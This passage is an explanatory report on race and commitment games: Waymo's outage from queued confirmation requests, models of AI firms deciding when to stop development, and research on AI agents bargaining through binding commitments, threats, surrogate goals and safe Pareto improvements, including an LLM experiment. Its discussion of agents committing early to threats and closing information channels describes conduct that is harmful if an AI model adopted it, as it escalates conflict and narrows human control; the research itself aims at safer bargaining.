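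Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the long waits to a backlog of confirmation requests. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

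A system like this can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, even if the cars become no more cautious. Suppose staff can answer ten requests a minute. There is little delay if eight arrive each minute, but if twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes twelve minutes to answer.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as trouble began, and warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. Roy (2025), in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, reported that experts wanted regulation of remote operations and that California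 regulators were looking into the incident.

Waymo said it would give its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and would improve its emergency procedures. These are sensible remedies for cars that are waiting for permission to move. Making such cars more willing to push ahead of other drivers would have done little to help.

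## AI developers that would stop if their rivals stopped

This section is about companies and countries rather than AI systems. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question about whether he would call for a pause if all his rivals were certain to join it. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that it is very hard to get an enforceable agreement in which both sides slow down.

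Fudenberg and Koh quote both men at the start of *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such coordination is hard. In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same steady speed. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. This risk depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, so it keeps growing as before if only one firm stops. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. A firm that stops can't start again, which Fudenberg and Koh justify by the cost of rebuilding its teams and infrastructure.

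### The stopping test

Suppose a firm's own progress adds 5% a year to its profits. The disaster rate λ, the probability per year of a disaster given that none has happened yet, starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. If the firm continues for a short time dt, all its future profits grow by 5%·dt, but it loses them with probability λ·dt. Continuing is worthwhile while λ is below 5%, so the firm should stop after five years. The discount rate doesn't affect the answer, because growth and disaster act on the same stream of future profits.

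This calculation treats the rival as standing still, which is too optimistic. Suppose the rival's progress takes 3% a year off the firm's profits. When both advance, each firm's profits grow by only 2% a year, so the two would do best to stop together at year two, when the disaster rate reaches 2%. The chance of a disaster is about 2% by then and about 12% by year five. Competition therefore makes the firms accept roughly six times the risk that is best for them jointly. Neither calculation includes the harm a disaster would do to anyone else.

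The two firms do at least stop at year five if each can see at once what the other does. If one stops then, the other has a rival that really is standing still, so the 5% test applies to it exactly and it stops too. The first firm can foresee this, and it gains nothing by waiting for the other to go first, since whichever goes second will follow immediately. But if a firm stopped at year four, its rival would keep going for another year, taking its customers while the danger continued.

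Stronger rivalry moves the stopping point later. Suppose a firm's progress adds 3% a year to the value of the market it competes for, and its share of that market depends heavily on its lead, so that progress adds another 7% a year when the firms are level. The test then allows them to continue until year ten. A firm whose rival had made no progress would stop just before year seven, because it would already have most of the market and gain little by taking more. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading technology always ends up between these two points. In such a market, one firm may stop before the other. UChicago Harris (2026) describes another model of AI firms, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, which likewise suggests that stopping may depend as much on economics as on technology.

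### Waiting for news that a rival has stopped

A firm can't always see that a rival has stopped developing AI, because the rival's existing products stay on sale and its researchers still come to work. The detection lag is the time between one party's act and the other party learning of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this lag is random, and a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still developing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

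This example uses the two firms from the first example after they have passed year five, and assumes the disaster rate has levelled off at 6% a year. Each firm earns $1 billion a year and discounts the future at 10% a year. The table shows the value of each outcome to one firm, in billions of dollars, for three average lags.

| Outcome for the firm | Lag of one month | Lag of one year | Lag of eight years |
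|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at once | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Its rival has stopped, and it stops on hearing the news | 9.99 | 9.91 | 9.57 |
| It stops first, and its rival stops on hearing the news | 9.93 | 9.24 | 7.14 |
| Neither ever stops | 7.14 | 7.14 | 7.14 |
| It stops, and its rival never does | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

When the lag is a month or a year, both firms would rather stop than race forever, but each would rather the other stopped first. The first to stop loses 3% of its profits a year to a rival that is still improving, and it still faces the 6% disaster rate. The second to stop makes some extra progress while its rival stands still. This is a war of attrition in which conceding means stopping.

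With a one-month lag, stopping second is worth about 66 million dollars more than stopping first. But each month that both keep racing costs each developer about 33 million dollars, because 2% growth in profits doesn't make up for a 6% risk of losing everything. So holding out is worthwhile for at most about two months on average. With a one-year lag, the advantage of stopping second is ten times as large, and the average hold-out could be about twenty months. The overshoot beyond year five is therefore of the same order as the lag. Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result for short enough lags, but it limits only the average overshoot, so an unlucky pair could race for much longer.

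When news takes too long, no firm gains by stopping first. Let α be the growth in profits from a firm's own progress, β the loss from its rival's, and r the discount rate. In this steady setting, racing for ever can sustain itself when the average lag is at least

(λ − α + β) / (r·α),

which is 0.04/0.005, or eight years, in the example. Each firm then races because it expects the other to race, and a disaster is certain sooner or later. The firms could also stop together if each expected the other to do so, so a long lag makes disaster possible but not inevitable.

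Eight years is far longer than any AI company could plausibly hide that it had stopped. The limit is shorter for a fast-growing industry with impatient investors. If a firm gains 50% a year from its own progress, loses 30% from its rival's, faces a disaster rate of 51% and has a discount rate of 25%, the limit falls to two and a half years. The limit is longer for a more dangerous technology, because racing forever becomes less attractive. So if firms know the danger and trust each other to respond to it, slow news alone is unlikely to cause an endless race.

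### A rival that may never stop

Trust may be the harder condition to meet. Fudenberg and Koh change their model slightly so that each firm may be a stubborn type that never stops. If a firm looks stubborn, its rival keeps racing, because racing gets the rival $7.14 billion, compared with $5.26 billion if it stopped alone. An ordinary firm therefore has nothing to gain by pretending to be stubborn. In Abreu and Gul's bargaining model, by contrast, looking stubborn makes the other side give in.

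Ordinary firms can still coordinate in two ways. One can stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on a date that each expects the other to keep. When that date comes, a firm is tempted to continue until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Waiting for proof saves the firm 1.88 billion dollars if the rival is unstoppable, and costs it only the loss from stopping late if the rival did stop.

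With an average lag of seven years, being late costs about 0.4 billion dollars, and keeping to the date is worthwhile only if the firm is at least 83% confident that its rival is an ordinary one. Stopping first requires 92% confidence, because the firm gains only 0.15 billion over racing for ever if the rival follows. Below 83% confidence, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 83% and 92%, the firms may stop together or race for ever, depending on what they expect. Above 92%, two ordinary firms are unlikely to race for ever, and become less likely to as their trust in each other grows.

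If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first is safer because the rival responds sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so it needs more trust to keep to an agreed date. Suppose each firm is 80% confident in the other. If news of a stop takes twelve years to arrive, they can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes seven, the firms are too tempted to wait for proof and stopping first is still too risky, so they race forever. If it takes five, stopping first becomes worthwhile and an endless race is no longer an equilibrium.

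When profits grow slowly, faster detection does harm only if lags last many years. In Fudenberg and Koh's plotted illustration, profits and danger both grow much faster. If one unit of time in their model is a year, a firm's own progress is worth 50% a year and the disaster rate is 100%. Two firms that each think there is only an 8% chance that the other is ordinary could coordinate on stopping if news takes more than about 28 months to arrive, would always race if it takes 7 to 28 months, and could coordinate again if it takes less than 7. A treaty that cut the lag from three years to one could therefore leave such firms worse off.

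When detection lags by a few weeks, the middle level of trust disappears and faster detection only helps. With a one-month lag in the slower example, a firm should stop first if it is at least 40% confident that its rival would follow. Instant detection would hardly lower that threshold, so inspection can't fully replace trust. A firm that promises to stop whatever others do is in effect offering to stop first, which would be a bad choice if its confidence is below the threshold.

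High trust doesn't remove the danger either. If each firm has a 90% chance of being ordinary and news takes a month to arrive, two ordinary firms have a less than 1% chance of racing forever. But there is a 19% chance that at least one firm is unstoppable, in which case the model makes disaster certain whatever the other firm does.

### Pauses that can be undone

A developer can pause a training run for a few weeks to fix a security problem while its rivals keep working. *Racing to Ruin* can't describe this well, because every stop in it is permanent. A rival that sees a permanent stop knows it can end the danger by stopping too, but it can't be sure of that after a temporary pause. On the other hand, a developer that can resume risks less by stopping first, and it can threaten to restart if its rival doesn't stop too.

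In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a development speed, from zero to full, at every moment. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed, slower than full-speed development. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm's technology stays within what safety can handle. Once it goes further, both firms face a disaster rate that may rise as the gap widens. The risk continues during a pause until safety catches up.

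In the earlier example, a firm's profits grow by 5% a year from its own progress at full speed and fall by 3% from its rival's. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' full speed, and the disaster rate is the same at any distance beyond the line. If both firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 1% a year without risk. If both race, their profits grow by 2% a year. When the disaster rate is below 1%, racing is better for both firms, so they can't sustain a joint slowdown.

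Between 1% and 2.5%, there are two equilibria, one in which both firms keep pace with safety and one in which both race. Both would be better off in the first, but if each expects the other to race whatever happens, both race. Above 2.5%, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. A leader at the safety line that slows to half speed gives up 2.5 points of growth but avoids a risk that outweighs the loss, so it is better off slowing down, even briefly and even against a rival that never does.

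Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 0.4% and 1%. But firms can still get stuck in the racing equilibrium, even if safety advances almost as fast as they do, when the disaster rate starts at zero at the line and rises steadily with distance from it.

In the model, one firm can also have a reason to slow down while the other does not. In the equilibrium with restraint, a leader at the safety line slows to safety's pace while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, and then both keep pace with safety. In the example above, a leader that is one year ahead would wait two years. A rival that keeps working during another firm's pause may therefore just be behind, so its work does not prove that restraint has failed.

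The leader's decision depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which slowing down leads to permanent safety if the rival then joins the slowdown. If the rival keeps racing, the same slowdown leaves the leader about 1.5% worse off than racing throughout. A leader that is already far beyond the safety line doesn't slow down at all, because it would lose too much growth and face too much danger while waiting. Restraint could therefore become harder the longer firms put it off.

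Restarting can also work as a punishment. Both firms develop AI no faster than safety work allows, but if either speeds up, both race from then on. In a wide range of cases, this threat can sustain restraint if both firms prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but a firm can make it only if it is able to restart.

The punishment works only if firms notice cheating. AI companies often have internal models that are more advanced than the ones they sell, so a firm could race in secret until it released the result. In the example, each year of secret racing gives the firm a lead of half a year's progress, which it keeps even if its rival then races too. With a disaster rate of 1.1%, restraint can last only if internal models stay hidden for no more than about nine months, but with a rate of 2%, they could stay hidden for almost twelve years. Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely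 large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside body that tracks a company's internal research, could shorten or remove this delay. They name METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a candidate. Firms might want such an evaluator out of self-interest, because it makes their restraint visible to rivals and gives those rivals less reason to race.

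Public calls for restraint in 2026 resemble this second model more than the first. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. By then, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

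These appeals fit the middle range of the model, where the firms are better off pacing but none can bring it about alone. Public agreement can also help there by changing what each firm expects of the others. But an endorsement is easy to make, so it is weak evidence of what a firm would do.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. A firm or country in that position would not stop even if it saw its rival stop. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries, such as the United States and China, as being in this position. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant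 tasks.

Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated programme without knowing the other's choice. One of them is certain to develop AGI first, which is worth A to that country and B to the other. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which stands for risks such as loss of control or new weapons.

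If the other country goes at normal speed, a country that accelerates raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 20% and c is 10. The expected prize then rises by 0.3 × 80, or 24, which is more than c, so accelerating is better. It is also better if the other country is already accelerating, because both countries then lose c whatever the first one does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate and get 50 each, though they would have had 60 each at normal speed.

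If c is 40, the gain of 24 no longer exceeds the cost, and a country that expects the other to go at normal speed will do the same. But if it expects the other to accelerate, it still accelerates, to avoid getting −4 instead of 20. This makes it a coordination game, like the later stage of Fudenberg and Koh's race. Despite the paper's title, Abraham and colleagues treat the prisoner's dilemma as one of two possible games, and which one applies depends on how the countries judge the risk.

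Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI. Until then, normal development may bring better returns than rushing. Suppose c is 10, which would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma, and the net gain from accelerating is 14. If there is a 90% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, a country stays at normal speed as long as that brings it at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it needs at least 14 more per round. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI seems closer. Threats to accelerate in response can help, but only if each country can detect what the other is doing.

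The two readings may also describe different stages of the same race. In the first example from *Racing to Ruin*, until year two, both firms are better off racing than stopping. From year two to year five, they would gain by stopping together, but each prefers to continue whatever its rival does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. After year five, each prefers to stop if the other does. In a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author makes a similar point about the first stage: when the probability of doom is very low, both sides may prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause.

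People who disagree about a pause may therefore disagree mainly about which stage the race has reached. *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes a 2025 argument by Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute that a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It would if China ignored the pause, but the dispute is over whether China would. On that question, the post presents a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, which finds that racing is not always a country's best strategy.

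### What would tell the two readings apart

The remarks at Davos are consistent with either a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. In both, a firm would rather everyone paused than everyone raced, so its chief executive could truthfully advocate a pause. If its rivals had already stopped and it could still go on, the firm would stop too in a coordination problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would keep going to get ahead.

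The best evidence would come from how other firms responded to a close rival's lasting, verifiable stop. If they stopped soon after learning of it, they were probably facing a coordination problem. But alarming test results could also lead several firms to stop independently in the same month, so stops that followed news of a rival's decision, rather than news of the danger, would be more convincing.

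We learn much less from a brief pause by one company. A rival that carries on may be in a prisoner's dilemma, but it may also doubt that the pause will last, be waiting for confirmation, or be catching up with a leader that has slowed down. If the paused company resumes work after a few weeks, we also can't see what its rivals would have done had the pause continued.

Better inspection would be another test. If firms face a coordination problem and mostly trust each other, fast and reliable news of each other's work should be enough to get some of them to stop. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, inspection alone would change nothing, and firms would hold back only if racing were penalized or the prize for coming first were smaller. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, inspection could help by making the threat of retaliation credible, so a slowdown after inspections began would not show which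 of the two problems the firms faced, coordination or a repeated dilemma. Continued racing under close inspection would be more informative. It would suggest either that the firms still see the danger as small compared with the profits, or that at least one of them expects another never to stop.

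## AI systems that can bind themselves: commit early or wait and look

A company that stops developing AI has trouble proving that it will not start again, because nobody can know what its managers will decide later. A software agent's decisions follow from its program, which its owner may be able to fix in advance and let others inspect. Such agents could make promises and threats that people cannot. When two of them interact, each would have to choose between committing early and waiting to see what the other has done.

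### Gaining by giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. Suppose two companies, North and South, each have an AI agent negotiating how to split 100 hours on a shared supercomputer. Each agent can demand either 60 hours or 40. If the demands total 100 hours or less, each company gets what its agent demanded, and any leftover hours go unused. If both agents demand 60, the companies go to court, which leaves each with the equivalent of 10 hours.

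If North's agent can no longer accept less than 60, and South's agent knows it, South's agent can yield and get 40 or insist and get 10. It yields, and North gets 60 because its agent can no longer settle for 40. The game is a form of chicken in which North's agent is the driver who cannot brake.

People find it hard to bind themselves. A human negotiator who swears never to go below 60 can still change her mind at the last minute, and the other side knows that. For software, a lasting commitment may take only a change to the code. The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of an AI system that hands the negotiation to a subagent bound by instructions that others can audit.

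Today's language models fall well short of this. Their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read like a rule. South would also need proof that the program it inspected was the one doing the bargaining. The arguments that follow are therefore mostly about future systems. Even for those, better verification would not automatically favour peace. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that readable decision procedures make cooperative commitments possible, but also make aggressive ones more credible and so more tempting.

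### The commitment race

If South's agent can bind itself too, each agent wants to commit before it has to respond to the other's commitment. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this could go wrong between agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Such an agent threatens anyone it expects to give in, and it gives in to any credible threat itself unless it has a reputation to protect. Between two such agents, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

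"First" refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, not to clock time. If North's agent commits at 9:00 and South's at 9:05, but North's message arrives at 9:10, the five-minute lead gives North no advantage, because South's agent chose without knowing about North's commitment. An agent can even act earlier by the clock and still be second in the order of learning. Suppose North's agent read South's program at 8:00 and worked out that it was certain to lock in a demand of 60. North's agent then yields to a commitment that South's agent hasn't made yet.

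The race rewards agents for committing before they have thought things through. In Kokotajlo's main example, two agents each bind themselves to punish bullies, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

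The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ a great deal. If South can use at most 50 of the 100 hours, the Nash solution gives each company 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives North 67 and South 33, because the most North could get is twice the most South could get. An agent for North that demands 67 in good faith then looks like a bully to an agent for South that expects 50, and both have bound themselves to fight.

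Kokotajlo labelled his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", though he later added that they had stood the test of time. He considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, and replies that AI systems could commit more easily, might be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about their reputation. These are reasons to worry, but they do not show how often races would occur.

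The argument also holds only if the other agent gives in. If South's agent would insist on 60 whatever it learned, North's agent would gain nothing by committing first. But an agent that reliably ignores others' commitments has in effect made one of its own, so the agents would instead compete to adopt that policy first.

### Committing in stages

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) gives the agents more choices than committing now or later. Each agent eventually settles on a program, a procedure for bargaining that can take the other agent's program into account. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half. The model divides time at T, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to.

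After T, the agents report their demands and what they will do if talks fail, such as walking away or fighting. They either agree on a division or lock in incompatible demands and carry out their fallback plans. The programs determine all of this, so most of the strategy happens before T.

In that earlier period, an agent can make partial commitments, which narrow its program without fully settling it. North's agent could bind itself never to accept less than 40 hours and leave open whether to ask for 60. This protects it if South's agent demands everything, and doesn't cause a clash if South's agent demands 60. An agent can also commit indirectly, by handing control to a successor whose goals or methods of reasoning others can check. Partial commitments weaken Kokotajlo's dilemma, since an agent can secure some influence early and postpone the details until it knows more.

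An agent can also use the time before T to think or to develop better ways to commit. And it can open or close information channels, such as a trusted server that reports whether the other agent has committed.

In the model, all commitments are fully credible, neither side has private information, and only two agents interact. It therefore leaves out reputation among many bargainers, which in Kokotajlo's account is the main reason everyday threats stay rare. It also leaves out the choices of the people who build the agents. DiGiovanni expects that adding private information and imperfect credibility would not change which remedies look most promising.

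### Why looking first can cost

A party that makes a decision alone never loses by getting free information. Suppose North's agent thinks there is a 70% chance that South's agent will demand 40 hours. If North's agent looks first, it can ask for whatever is left and get an average of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 hours. If it demands 60 without looking, it gets an average of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45. Looking would be better at any probability below 100%.

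This changes if South's agent can respond to the fact that North's agent looked. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* describes a hypothetical server where agents register their programs. An agent that reads the other's program before choosing its own probably does so to adapt to it. South's agent can therefore include a clause that demands more from any agent that has looked. It could get the same effect by watching the server and locking in a high demand as soon as another agent reads its entry.

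Faced with such a clause, an agent that looks finds a demand of 60 and settles for 40. Let q be the probability that South's agent demands 40 from an agent that has not looked. Demanding 60 blind is then worth

60q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 50q,

which is more than 40 only if q is above 60%. At 70% it is worth 45, so North's agent does better to stay uninformed. If it isn't sure that the clause exists, the average value of looking lies somewhere between 54 and 40, and staying blind is better only if the clause is at least 64% likely.

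South's agent can make the same calculation. If each is 70% confident that the other will ask for 40, both demand 60 without looking, and each company ends up with 10 hours. Their arithmetic was correct, but it relied on mistaken beliefs about each other. DiGiovanni does not claim that such clashes are inevitable. Whether an agent takes the risk depends on its beliefs, its tolerance for risk and how bad a conflict would be. If each agent were only 50% confident, neither would demand 60 without looking, and they would not clash.

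An agent may also want to close a channel to protect itself. Suppose North's agent plans to use a sophisticated program but needs a month before it can prove that it is bound to that program. If news still reaches it during that month, South's agent can lock in a demand for 60, wait for North's agent to find out, and be sure of getting 60. If North's agent has closed the channel, the same demand succeeds only if North's program happens to demand 40, so South's agent must be more than 60% confident of that for the gamble to be worthwhile. Closing the channel may therefore deter the early demand. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky, because the other side may close its own channel for the same reason, and both would then commit without knowing what the other had done.

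In reputational bargaining, a bluff becomes convincing only as the bluffer holds out. Here, the agents' commitments are real and believable from the start, so the agents can be locked into a clash before either has waited.

### Programs that read each other

Software might avoid the clash by making its choice depend on the other side's program. In a program game, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalised in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. This can make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. If both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect",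 they both get 3. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to change.

The method works because both players want the same improvement, from 2 each to 3 each. Bargainers, however, disagree over which good outcome to choose. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two assistants scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get nothing.

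An assistant can submit a rigid program, which always names its own person's favourite slot, or a flexible one. The flexible program also names the favourite slot, but gives way if the other program is rigid. Against a flexible program, a rigid one gets 3 and a flexible one gets 0, because two flexible programs each name their own person's favourite. Against a rigid program, a rigid one gets 0 and a flexible one gets 1. The rigid program is therefore better if the other program is more than 25% likely to be flexible. If both assistants think the other is that likely to be flexible, both will submit rigid programs and name different slots, even though either could have submitted a program that gave way.

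A program could instead lower its demand whenever it detects a clash. North's program would ask for 60 hours and drop to 40 if South's program also asked for 60. But South's agent then has a reason to demand 60 from any program that does this. The flexible program gets 40, the same as North's agent would get by looking first, so the blind demand again looks better to an agent that is more than 60% confident.

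### Agents that reason alike

Two agents might coordinate without reading anything if each knows that the other reasons as it does. Suppose both apply exactly the same procedure to the same evidence, so they are certain to make the same demand. Then either both get 10 hours or both get 40, so both ask for 40. Identical reasoning deadlocked the five philosophers, but it helps here because two low demands are compatible.

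Even partial similarity can prevent a clash. Suppose North's agent thinks South's will make the same choice it does with probability s, and will otherwise demand 40 with probability q. Demanding 60 is then worth 10 + 50q(1 − s) hours. If q is 90%, that is 55 hours with no similarity, but less than 40 when s is above one third, so North's agent should then demand 40.

DiGiovanni doubts that agents can count on this. Two agents may accept the same general theory of decision-making but describe the situation differently, notice different evidence, take different shortcuts in their calculations or know different things when they commit. The numerical example suggests that the similarity need not be perfect, but each agent still has to believe in it. Nobody has measured how closely the choices of independently built systems would match in such a dispute.

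Updateless reasoning is a related proposal. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about the other side. It can think for as long as it likes and then act on the commitment that would have been wise at the start, so it avoids the haste in Kokotajlo's race. Updateless reasoning might also save the two enemies of bullying, if further thought led them to accept each other's idea of fairness.

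Updateless reasoning does not settle who gets the 60 hours. An updateless agent that discovers a demand of 60 may still refuse to yield, because a policy of yielding would have invited the demand. If both agents reason this way, neither adapts to the other, just as if they had chosen without seeing each other's demands. Kokotajlo counts switching to updateless reasoning as making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to race to adopt it.

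### Making the conflict less harmful

Another approach keeps the demands the same but makes a clash less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduce it with an example in which two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each can send an army to claim it or hold back. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. If both claim it, they go to war and each gets −3.

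Each country leaves the choice to an expert commission. The governments can agree to bind both commissions to new rules, under which neither raises an army and a commission makes a claim by sending its country's leader. Two rival claims are then harmless and give each country a payoff of 1. The governments tell their commissions to treat this result as being as bad as war, with a payoff of −3. The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever those choices would have led to war, the two leaders now meet in the desert instead.

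In the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in one case out of 16. Each country gets 0.75 on average, which rises to 1 under the new rules. The governments don't need to know these probabilities, since the change helps or makes no difference no matter how the commissions play. But each government must make its instruction depend on the other's, because an unarmed country facing an army would lose 5.

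A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces it to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Suppose a rival threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the market. Bob can make his agent care as much about the rival burning 100 dollars as about the rival running the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

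Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive harmless one, and checked whether a model responded to both alike. Instructing the model to do so worked much worse than two other methods. One trained the model on its own responses to ordinary threats. The other used three separate prompts to detect a harmless threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and then ask for a response without mentioning the surrogate goal. Keeping the last prompt separate matters because a model may give in less often if the prompt shows that the threat is harmless.

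The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. These results show that the behaviour is achievable, at least for a choice between giving in and refusing. But a rival has no reason to switch to the harmless threat unless it believes in the surrogate goal, and the results don't show that it would.

### Whether bargainers would accept the substitute

Making conflict less damaging could encourage higher demands. Suppose North and South agree that if both agents demand 60, a simulated court case will replace the real conflict and leave each company with 30 hours instead of 10. In the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, each agent demands 60 in 40% of negotiations, so both do so 16% of the time, and each company gets 40 hours on average. If the agents keep demanding 60 at the same rate, the simulated case raises that average to 43.2 hours.

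But if the agents take the milder result into account, demanding 60 is worth 30 + 30q, which exceeds 40 once q is above one third. In the new equilibrium, each demands 60 two-thirds of the time, clashes rise to 44%, and the average falls back to 40, eliminating the whole benefit. The governments in the desert example avoid this by instructing their commissions to keep treating a clash as a war.

In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore looks for conditions that would reassure the other side. One condition is that an agent demands the same as it would have if its counterpart had refused to take part in the substitute. A stricter condition is that it demands the same as it would have if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would refuse. An agent that asks for 60% whether or not the other takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the stricter one if it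 would have asked for only 50% when expecting a refusal. The Center considers it an open question which condition bargainers would insist on. Either may be hard to verify because it concerns what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose.

The parties may also disagree about which substitute to use, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly address this with renegotiation programs. Each program first computes the result of both sides following their ordinary strategies. If that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they keep to the ordinary strategies. In the scheduling example, two rigid assistants could both propose slot 3, which gives each person a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

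They prove that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player is willing to renegotiate at least up to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. For North and South, the efficient outcomes are 60–40 and 40–60, so a clash would leave each with 40 hours, the same as if it had given way. The guarantee is weaker if an agent can demand all 100 hours, because the lowest efficient payoff is then zero. Even that would be valuable in a dispute where fighting gives both sides negative payoffs.

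The proof assumes that the agents commit independently, that they can check how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, and that they don't expect the other side to punish an offer to renegotiate. The Center says unpublished work suggests that the first assumption may be unnecessary. It also says that one of the published algorithms needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) explores safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises others can check afterwards.

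An early commitment could also rule these methods out. A developer may have good safety reasons to forbid its AI system from ever changing its goals without human approval, but the system then could not adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human was available. The Center suggests including an exception for such emergencies.

### Whether to expect an equilibrium

Most of the standoff models in earlier sections predict a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's plan is the best reply to the other's actual plan. DiGiovanni thinks this is the wrong starting point for agents that can bind themselves. A best reply requires accurate expectations, and these agents may avoid the information that would make their expectations accurate. He would instead predict each agent's choice from what it is likely to believe about the other.

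Defenders of equilibrium can reply that capable agents will learn to predict each other from past behaviour, and theorems about repeated play support this. DiGiovanni answers that a dispute with very high stakes may look nothing like earlier ones, and that the other agent's beliefs will have changed since then. He also doesn't expect all rational agents to think alike. He suggests that there may be several clusters of similar agents who predict each other well but predict outsiders poorly.

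The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* works within the equilibrium approach and considers mechanisms such as contracts that make payments depend on what each agent does. Its central theorem is that if every player strictly prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium, these mechanisms can make that outcome an equilibrium too. This is consistent with DiGiovanni's view, because the theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, while he doubts that agents will reach one. When both agents demand 60 hours, for example, they aren't in an equilibrium, since each would rather have asked for 40.

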